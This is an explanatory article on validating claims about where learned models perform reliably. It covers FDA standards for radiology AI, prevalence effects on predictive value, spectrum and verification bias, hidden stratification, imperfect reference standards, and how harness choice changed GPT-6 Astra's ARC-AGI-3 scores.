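# Validation standards for claims about where learned models generalise reliably

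## What a claim of reliable performance says

Developers build a learned model by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. To train a model to find tumours in scans, for instance, they adjust its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the diagnoses on file for thousands of past scans. They then test the model on a limited number of further cases. Doctors, buyers and regulators care about how it performs on later cases, which nobody has tested. Validation is the gathering of evidence that performance on the tested cases will carry over to the untested ones. When it does, researchers say that the model generalises.

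Medicine has the most developed standards for validating claims about where a model performs reliably. People who evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) have to validate the same kind of claim, but for populations that are harder to define. In both fields, a claim has to be specific before evidence can count for or against it.

A specific claim identifies the system, meaning the exact model version and its decision threshold, the score above which the program reports a finding. For a frontier model, the system also includes the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, with its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The claim also specifies the task and the target population, meaning the cases, users and settings to which the developer wants the claim to apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this the "intended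 use population". It helps to state the setting and user separately, because the same output can help a specialist and mislead a novice. Finally, the claim includes the measure, with a minimum level, and the reference standard, which is the procedure that determines the right answer for each test case. The reference standard could be a biopsy, an expert panel or an answer key. Each is sometimes wrong, so the claim should specify which one the testers used.

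The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) sets out most of these parts for one kind of medical software, computer-assisted detection devices in radiology, which mark places in an image where a clinician may find something abnormal. It covers clinical testing of devices that makers submit through the premarket route known as 510(k). It is not binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. Such devices still reach the market regularly. For example, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports a 510(k) clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray detector built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs.

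The table below gives two illustrative claims in full. The medical claim is about a type of device that the FDA uses as an example, a detector of polyps (growths on the bowel wall) for CT colonography, an X-ray scan of the bowel. The frontier-model claim uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games.

| Part of the claim | Medical claim | Frontier-model claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 of a polyp detector, at its factory threshold | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, in ARC Prize's Standard harness |
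| Task | Mark polyps of 6 mm or more on CT colonography | Work out and complete turn-based games without instructions |
| Target population | Adults without symptoms who attend for bowel screening | New games built to the same format and design rules as the test games |
| Setting and user | Hospital radiologists, who read each scan alone first and then look at the marks | The model plays alone, with no code execution or web search |
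| Measure and minimum level | With the marks, radiologists detect at least 90% of patients who have such a polyp and clear at least 90% of those who have none | A score of at least 60% for efficiency relative to human players |
| Reference standard | Colonoscopy, with laboratory examination of any tissue removed | The game's rules decide whether a level is complete; the median number of actions among people who completed it sets the human level |

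"The model reaches 90%" fills in almost none of these rows. The 90% could be the share of polyps that the program marked, or the share of patients with polyps in whom it marked at least one. If a patient has three polyps and the program marks one, it has found a third of the polyps but still counts as successful for that patient. For the FDA, the choice of unit depends on the intended use and the expected effect on practice. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the 90% is standalone performance, with no human using the output, or the performance of radiologists who could see the marks. It also omits the patients, the scanners and who judged what counted as a polyp.

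### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive in people who have the condition, and specificity is the probability that it is negative in people who do not. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises while specificity falls. A sensitivity figure means little without its specificity, because a program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

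The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is useful for comparing models before a threshold has been chosen, but clinicians need a threshold to act on a model's scores. That is presumably why the FDA recommends an ROC summary as part of the primary analysis and also asks for sensitivity and specificity at the point where a clinician would act.

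Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 1,000 patients, about 200 of them turn out to have the condition. A model can have an excellent AUC but poor calibration, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every risk reported by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged, but the risks a doctor might quote to patients would be half what they should be.

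The positive predictive value answers what a patient with a positive result wants to know: how likely is it that I have the disease? It is the share of positive results that are correct. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the condition. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

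### One model, two populations

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 10,000 people in two places.

Of 10,000 people at a referral clinic, half have the disease. The model correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 who have it and raises 500 false alarms among the 5,000 who don't. The positive predictive value is therefore 90%, since 4,500 of the 5,000 positive results are correct.

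In a screening programme of 10,000 people, 1% have the disease, or 100 people. The model correctly flags 90 of them, but it also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are right, or about 8%.

The model is the same in both settings, but the claim "a positive result is right nine times in ten" is true at the clinic and badly wrong in the screening programme. For the claim to be true in the screening programme, with sensitivity still at 90%, the model could produce only 10 false alarms among 9,900 healthy people, a specificity of about 99.9%.

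Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not show this, because it is 90% in both places. A program that labelled everyone in the screening programme healthy would be 99% accurate.

Calibration worsens in the same way. Suppose the model labelled each positive result at the clinic "90% risk", and this was accurate there. If it used the same label in screening without adjustment, only 8% of the people given that label would be ill. The FDA warns of a related error in test design, where a study includes a higher proportion of diseased cases than the target population. The study's predictive values are then biased, and correcting them requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study.

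Sensitivity and specificity change less between populations because neither is calculated from prevalence, but they still depend on which diseased and which healthy people are in the sample. For example, a clinic's patients may have large, obvious polyps while a screening programme finds small ones, in which case sensitivity is also lower in the screening programme. It therefore makes little sense to call a model "validated" without naming the population and the use.

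The meaning of a performance claim also depends on where the test cases came from. Internal validation uses data held back from the same source as the development data, such as a fifth of one hospital's scans. External validation uses data from a place, time or source not used to develop the model, because a model can learn patterns specific to the hospital where it was developed. Either test can produce a figure of "90% sensitivity", but an internal figure doesn't show whether the model would perform as well at other hospitals.

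### One model, two harnesses

A version number and a threshold mostly define "the system" for a polyp detector, but defining it for a frontier model takes much more. A result from September 2026 gives a measure of the difference.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets a small game with no instructions and has to work out the goal and how the pieces behave by playing. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two headline scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores come from the same semi-private set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the model companies' servers to run the test.

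The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long history into a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from July, explains why this matters so much. After each action the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning, and once the history passed 175,000 characters it dropped the oldest messages. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game afresh at every move, from a record that was itself shrinking. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,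 with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way, and at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

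The headline comparison is between maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. When both harnesses use the same effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum, 45 at high and about 80 at low. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Smaller differences are less reliable because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" in the right-hand column may well be due to chance. Oddly, "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

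The percentages measure efficiency relative to the number of actions human players needed, not the share of games solved. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true because the first claim is about whether humans can solve the games and the second is about how efficiently they do so.

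The right score to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison across companies, and adds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because customers will use the model with those settings. A buyer comparing models on equal terms needs the Standard score, while a developer who will turn on the provider's memory features learns more from the score obtained with OpenAI's product settings.

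The mistakes came from mixing results from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large jump. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra surpassed the human efficiency baseline on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't include the harness, which ARC Prize's page lists as the Provider Adapter.

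Reasoning effort can cause the same problem as the harness. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI edited its launch post after publication to change Sol's score on the security benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so it did not describe the product's performance.

A claim of reliable performance needs to name the population of tasks as well as the harness. The Decoder reports an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A score on known games can therefore be worthless as evidence about new ones. The Opus result is no reason to dismiss the 99.9%, though, because the Provider Adapter uses general features that any developer can call and contains no strategy for a particular game. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed,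 closed-ended rules, and ARC Prize does not present success on them as proof of general intelligence.

Medical regulators now face the harness problem too. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, models that produce text or other open-ended output. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such a device can change when its maker alters the underlying model, the prompts, the retrieval of documents, the guardrails or the logic that ties the steps together. A version number for the model alone would not record most of these changes. Users can also type whatever they like, which makes it harder to confine the intended use and the population from which anyone could draw test cases.

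## Drawing test cases from the stated population

Testers can identify the population for a polyp detector, which is adults without symptoms who attend for a bowel scan. They can't test the detector on all of these people, partly because many haven't had their scan yet, so they use a sample. The result applies to the population only as far as the sample resembles it.

### From criteria to cases

Testers begin with inclusion and exclusion criteria, which turn the description of a population into rules that a clerk could apply to a patient's record. For the polyp detector, the criteria might include everyone over 50 without symptoms who had a CT colonography at one of four hospitals last year, and exclude anyone with earlier bowel surgery. Each exclusion narrows the claim. If the testers throw out blurred scans, their result applies only to clear scans, and a hospital whose old scanner often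 produces blurred ones learns little from it.

More patients usually meet the criteria than a study can use, so testers need a selection method that doesn't favour any kind of patient. In random sampling, they list all the eligible patients and select from the list at random. In consecutive sampling, they take every eligible patient in order of arrival until they have enough. Random sampling gives each patient a known chance of selection, which the standard formulas for uncertainty require. Consecutive sampling is easier in a busy clinic and prevents staff from skipping awkward cases, but patients who arrive in winter may differ from those who arrive in summer. The FDA accepts consecutive cases from each participating site. It also recommends that manufacturers compare the sample's clinical, imaging and pathological characteristics with those of the target population.

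Many published studies don't give readers enough information to make that comparison. *REFORMS*, a set of consensus recommendations for research that uses machine learning, cites a survey in which only 9 of 32 quantitative papers in a top sociology journal let a reader identify the target population with confidence. In another survey it cites, 105 of 152 papers on clinical prediction models reported their eligibility criteria. Consecutive recruitment may be even less common. *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation*, a review of eye scans, found it in two of its five studies, and cites a review of glaucoma scans in which 8 of 30 papers reported consecutive or random selection. These counts are small and come from studies of scanners, not AI, so they show only that the weakness is common in diagnostic research.

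### Selection bias and spectrum bias

Selection bias occurs when the sample doesn't represent the target population. For software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain more obvious disease, and more images taken under ideal conditions, than a routine screening programme would produce. The software would then score better on the vendor's data than in screening. A less visible cause, according to the FDA, is that retrospective studies, which use existing records, can only select from patients who have images on file, so they miss anyone whose doctor never ordered a scan.

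Spectrum bias is a form of selection bias in which the sample leaves out whole groups, such as everyone with mild disease. It often comes from case-control sampling, where researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in diseased people divided by the odds in healthy people. A threefold overestimate of the ratio can correspond to a much smaller overestimate of sensitivity and specificity. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a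 ratio of 81, and a third of that, 27, corresponds to a test with about 84% on both measures.

Oh and Lopez-Jimenez (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured the effect in 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients. They built two models to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They built the "clear-cut" model from patients with severe narrowing and patients with none, while the "full-range" model had to separate severe narrowing from everything else, including mild and moderate narrowing.

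On clear-cut patients, the clear-cut model had an AUC of 0.91, with sensitivity and specificity both at 84%. On the full range of patients, its AUC fell to 0.86 and its specificity to 73%, so false alarms rose from 16% to 27% of the people without severe disease. Sensitivity barely changed, at 83%, presumably because the severely ill patients were of the same kind in both tests. The full-range model's AUC was 0.87, only slightly higher than the clear-cut model's 0.86. Leaving out the intermediate patients therefore did the model little harm but inflated its reported performance. Oh and Lopez-Jimenez call the effect modest in this example.

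A test's accuracy can differ between groups of patients without misleading a doctor. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a "spectrum effect". It becomes a spectrum bias when it also changes how far a test result should shift the estimate of a patient's risk. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in older women, and 72% and 92% in younger women. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine in both groups (90/10 and 72/8). A negative result is less reassuring for younger women, because the test misses 28% of cases among them and 10% among older women. In data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, Elie and Coste found that age, study setting and human papillomavirus infection all affected sensitivity or specificity, but only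 some of these factors also caused a spectrum bias.

### Enrichment and stress tests

A test set that mirrors the target population must be large when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, testers need about 10,000 patients to find 100 with the disease. The FDA therefore permits enrichment, in which the test set has a higher proportion of diseased or abnormal cases than the target population. A set of 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients estimates sensitivity as precisely as the 10,000 would, but specificity less precisely.

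Predictive values from an enriched set don't apply to the target population, just as the clinic's 90% didn't hold in the screening programme. Researchers can instead calculate the value for a realistic prevalence. For example, *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* reports that its model would have a positive predictive value of 12.5% if 1% of X-rays showed pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung.

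Enrichment can also change how clinicians read scans. If they notice that half the scans in a study are abnormal, they may read differently than they do at work, which would bias their sensitivity, specificity and AUC too. The FDA calls this context bias. It doesn't affect a detector that scores each image separately with a fixed threshold, so it matters mainly when clinicians take part in the test.

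A stress test is enriched with cases that clinicians find hard, but these must still belong to the target population. The FDA gives small polyps as a suitable choice for a general polyp detector. It encourages stress tests because they show how the device performs in important subgroups and need fewer cases. However, they can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the device's marks raise radiologists' sensitivity from 60% to 80% for small polyps, and from 95% to 96% for large ones. If a fifth of polyps in practice are small, the average gain is 4.8 percentage points. In a stress test where four-fifths are small, it is 16.2 points. Testers can recover the 4.8-point figure if they report the two sizes separately and know the proportions in practice.

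The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the device itself performed on them. A maker who kept the polyps its detector had found and dropped those it had missed could produce any sensitivity it liked. Removing the cases that a model gets right also distorts comparisons. Suppose two models each answer a random half of 1,000 questions correctly. If testers remove every question that model A got right, A scores zero on the remaining 500, while B still gets about half of them right, although the two models are equally good. The same problem arises when builders of language-model benchmarks keep only the questions that current models fail, so those models' low scores partly result from the selection.

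### Subgroups that an average hides

Even when a test sample is perfectly random, average performance mostly reflects the largest groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies models that perform badly on a smaller group nobody has labelled, and calls the presence of such groups hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look and behave differently, so a test that records only "lung cancer" can't show that a model misses one kind.

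Their most worrying example comes from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed an existing model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The team labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

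The model had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. But a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. If all three AUCs were calculated with the same comparison images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The reported value is lower, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't explain why. The positive predictive values were 90% with a drain and 60% without, but that difference may partly reflect how common pneumothorax was in each group.

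A model can also do badly on a subgroup without any misleading cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but roughly a third of the misses.

They tried several ways of finding such groups. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that matter and label the test cases by subgroup, which works only for subgroups that somebody thought of. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains. This needs no list, but an expert can easily overlook a rare pattern. They also clustered the images by the model's internal representation, so that people could compare clusters with high and low error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains,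 against 84% of the low-error cluster, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint. On a set of limb X-rays, clustering found almost nothing, even though the AUC ranged from 0.76 for degenerative joint disease to 0.98 for metal hardware.

Researchers still haven't solved the problem of identifying which subsets of a population to test separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends clearly marking subsets of the test set, such as patient groups or scanners, which requires records of those attributes. Yet *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match recorded attributes. Clustering cases by a network's internal representation may miss failures too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that developers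 train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a difference in image quality that causes errors may leave little trace in that representation.

Some evidence suggests that better labels prevent the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial chest X-ray model trained to recognise 124 separate findings. On 2,557 examinations, its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and a fall of more than 0.05 for patients without drains was statistically unlikely. The largest fall was for patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup in the study that the training labels didn't cover. The result is encouraging, but several of the researchers worked for the vendor, only 65 of the ordinary pneumothorax cases had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

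Testers can also exclude the misleading cases. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out every image with a drain and still reported AUCs above 0.94. That test matches the claim a hospital would care about, that the model finds pneumothorax in untreated patients.

The FDA's rule on subgroups depends on what the maker claims. Where appropriate, a study should contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval. This is a binding requirement for one class of device, medical image analysers. A subgroup needs its own statistical power, meaning enough cases to have a good chance of confirming a real effect, only if the maker makes a specific claim about it. For example, a company that says its detector works for adults in bowel screening has to prove this separately for people over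 75 only if it advertises the detector for that group. A company making several such claims has to plan a statistical correction in advance, because each extra comparison is another chance for a claim to pass by chance. The rule keeps studies affordable, but a device may be cleared with only a rough estimate of its performance in a group where it does poorly.

### Two other ways to limit a claim

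Regulators use computer models to predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating these models. One is that a model should have a defined "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which it predicts with a given reliability. Modellers usually derive this domain from the training data. They might check whether a new chemical's weight and solubility lie within the range of the training chemicals, whether the training set contained its structural fragments, and how similar its nearest neighbours are. If the chemical falls outside the domain, they treat the prediction as unreliable. Unlike a description of a patient population, an applicability domain lets the user check each new case.

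Medical researchers have tried something similar by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes*, these methods detect stark outliers but do poorly on subtle changes in how a machine took the image. Some products reject cases. The chest X-ray model that Seah and colleagues tested rejected 11 of 2,568 examinations as unsuitable, and they left those out of the analysis. None of the 11 showed a pneumothorax, so excluding them made little difference in that study. But a model that rejected a tenth of its cases could look very accurate while leaving the hardest ones to the staff, so the rejection rate should be reported with the score.

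SAE International's J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. A motorway system might be restricted to divided roads, speeds below 60 km/h and dry daylight. The maker chooses these limits, and a system that drives without constant supervision has to detect when it is about to leave them so that it can hand over to the driver or stop safely.

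After defining an operational design domain, engineers still need to sample test cases from across it. A thousand hours of testing on sunny afternoons could fall entirely within the domain and still provide little evidence of how the system performs in light rain at dusk. Engineers need either to know how often each condition occurs and sample in proportion, or to test the conditions separately.

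### The population of a general-purpose model

Either kind of boundary is hard to draw around a general-purpose language model. Developers rarely publish the full training data, so outsiders can't work out an applicability domain, and people use the same model for tasks as different as answering tax questions, composing poems and writing software. Anyone who tests such a model has to choose a population, and many don't state which one they chose.

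In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark builders choose test cases. They were interested in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 found 2,189 candidates, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 benchmarks and answered a long questionnaire about each.

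Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Convenience sampling, where builders take whatever dataset is at hand, was the only method in 12.3%. The review gives inconsistent totals for convenience sampling. One passage gives 27.0% for all benchmarks that used it, while another adds 27.0% to the 12.3%, which would make 39%. The most common approach, used in 55.2% of benchmarks, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items within it. This can give good coverage, but the builder chooses the proportions. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

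These percentages are approximate. Usually one expert coded each paper. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

A convenience sample can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. A claim can also cover a broader population than the sample represents. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable when people read the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", which covers a much larger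 population of tasks.

Without a population to sample from, researchers can check whether different tests of an ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this approach from psychology. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). Such agreement is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, but it can't show that they cover what users need. Ten benchmarks made of exam questions could agree perfectly and all leave out the same kinds of work.

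Testers who want a more definite population for a general-purpose model have roughly these choices:

| Source of the tasks | Claim that a score can support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write questions on a subject | The model answers questions of this kind and difficulty | How often anyone needs such answers |
| Testers select occupations and collect typical tasks from people who do the work | The model can do these kinds of task in these occupations | Work that doesn't fit in a written brief, and uses outside paid jobs |
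| Testers draw at random from logs of real use | The model handles what this product's users asked for in that period | Other products' users, and requests that people don't yet make |

Questions that testers write themselves suit narrow claims and can include rare or difficult material that a random sample would almost never contain. The average score is harder to interpret. If testers write 50 questions on contract law and 50 on cookery, it describes a mixture that exists only in the benchmark. Statisticians can treat the questions as a sample and estimate generalized accuracy over a wider set, but that set matches a real population only if the testers sampled from one.

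Governments publish employment and wage figures by occupation, which give testers something close to a list of the population. Testers can use these figures to decide which jobs to include and how much weight to give each, and OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in this way. The selection of tasks within each job is weaker. A lawyer can easily hand over a memo to be drafted, but not a negotiation that depends on three months of phone calls, so tasks with a clear brief and a finished document are likely to be over-represented.

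Sampling from usage logs is the closest equivalent to enrolling consecutive patients at a clinic, and it gives the best support for a claim about a product's current users. But logs have their own selection bias. People stop asking for things the model did badly, so the logs may contain too few of the tasks it does badly, and users will bring different tasks once a better version arrives. Testers also have to decide what counts as one case. If they sample conversations, a few heavy users can dominate the result, whereas sampling users first gives each person equal weight. Dangerous requests are so rare in ordinary use that a random sample may contain none, so to test a claim about misuse, testers have to deliberately add more of them, as a clinical study might add patients with a rare disease.

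## How the right answer is fixed

After drawing a sample, testers need a reference standard that gives the right answer for every case in it. Any mistakes in that standard affect the model's score.

### Medical reference standards

The FDA calls the work of establishing each patient's true status "truthing", and the clinicians who do it "truthers". It asks makers of detection devices to explain which kind of evidence they used and why. The main kinds fail in different ways:

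| Reference standard | How it settles the answer | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue under a microscope | The needle can miss the tumour, and doctors rarely take tissue from people who seem healthy |
| Laboratory test | A laboratory looks for a substance or organism in a sample | The sample may contain too little of it to detect |
| Another device | A more detailed scan settles what a simpler one shows | The second device has its own errors |
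| Follow-up | Doctors repeat the scan or examine the patient months later | Disease may start after the first image, and some patients don't return |
| Expert panel | Clinicians interpret the case, often with more information than the model had | Experts disagree, and they can all overlook the same thing |

Researchers often combine these methods. In a cancer study, they might use biopsy results for patients with a suspicious scan and count everyone else as cancer-free after two years without symptoms.

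An expert panel needs the most explanation, because its answers depend on who sits on it and what they know. The FDA asks for the number of truthers (panel members), their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, the clinical information they saw and any criteria they applied. It also asks how the maker combined their opinions. If only one of three radiologists marks a spot as a nodule, a majority vote classes it as healthy, while a rule that accepts any mark classes it as a nodule that the model should have found. Where appropriate, the confidence intervals should allow for variation between truthers as well as between patients.

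The people who set the right answers (the truthers) should also be different from the clinicians who read the scans in the study. If a radiologist helps set the right answers and wrongly calls a scar a tumour, she will probably make the same mistake when she reads that scan again to measure how well radiologists do without the device. The study will then count her mistake as a correct answer.

### Verification bias

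Verification bias arises when testers know the true status of only some patients and calculate performance from those patients alone. It is common because many reference standards are invasive or expensive, so doctors use them mainly on people who already have a suspicious result.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 80 of the 100 people with cancer and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors biopsy all 170 flagged people but only a tenth of the other 830, and those 83 biopsies find 2 cancers. Evaluating the model only on people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82 cancers flagged), which is far too high, and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171 healthy people cleared), which is far too low.

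If the doctors chose the 83 at random, testers can repair the estimate by counting each of them ten times, which restores the 20 missed cancers and the 810 correct negatives. The repair fails if the doctors chose people with symptoms, who would be more likely to have cancer than the rest of the unflagged group.

Testers might instead assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy. In this example, the specificity is then about right, at 90%, but the sensitivity is still too high, at 98%, because 18 missed cancers count as correct negatives. The FDA classes a failure to follow up people with negative results as an imperfect reference standard, since some of those people have the wrong label.

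### How an imperfect standard distorts a score

Even when every patient has a label, some labels will be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It labels 90 of the 100 diseased patients as diseased, along with 45 of the 900 healthy ones. In total, 135 patients are labelled diseased and 865 healthy.

A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 people who are really ill. Measured against the standard, it would flag only 90 of the 135 "diseased" cases, an apparent sensitivity of 66.7%, and clear 855 of the 865 "healthy" cases, an apparent specificity of 98.8%. The testers would conclude that the model misses a third of the disease, although all 45 apparent misses are errors in the labels.

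The apparent sensitivity of a perfect model is the standard's positive predictive value, so it depends heavily on prevalence. With the same standard and a prevalence of 1%, the perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of about 15%. In an enriched test set where half the patients are ill, its apparent sensitivity would be 95% and its apparent specificity 90%. Enrichment therefore makes the model's sensitivity less understated but its specificity more so.

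This calculation might suggest that imperfect standards always make models look worse than they are. They do so when the model and the standard make unrelated mistakes. When they make the same mistakes, the model looks better. The table below compares three models against the standard just described, at 10% prevalence:

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
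|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| As accurate as the standard, with unrelated errors | 90% | 95% | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| As accurate as the standard, with identical errors | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but one seems mediocre and the other flawless. The one that seems flawless also scores higher than the perfect model, so a hospital choosing by these scores would buy the wrong product.

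The model and the reference standard are likely to share errors when they rely on the same evidence. If a tumour doesn't show on a chest X-ray, neither the model nor a panel that sees only the X-ray can see it. Shared errors are also likely when the same radiologists label the training data and set the right answers for the test, because the model learns their habits. A biopsy or a CT scan gives more independent evidence, so it can expose mistakes that a panel would share with the model.

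### Testing agreement without a reference standard

Some medical tasks have no definitive answer even in principle. One is segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. Four good radiologists will draw four different outlines around the same lung nodule. Testers usually merge these into one, for instance by keeping every pixel that most of the radiologists included, and then measure how much the model's outline overlaps the merged one. They must also decide how much overlap is enough, and no clinical cutoff is widely accepted.

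In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, Hu, Sahiner and colleagues propose avoiding both steps by testing whether the model disagrees with the experts more than the experts disagree with each other. They work at the FDA, but their papers are research, not agency policy.

The first version, which they published in 2025, measures overlap with the Dice coefficient. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It equals 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't touch. For every image, the testers calculate the average Dice coefficient between the model and each expert, and the average over all pairs of experts. Since 1 − Dice measures disagreement, the test statistic is:

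δ = average of (1 − Dice) between model and experts − average of (1 − Dice) between experts

The testers average δ over the images and calculate a confidence interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the model agrees with the experts on the panel less than they agree with each other, so it isn't interchangeable with them. If the whole interval is below zero, the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other, which can happen if it draws something like an average of their outlines.

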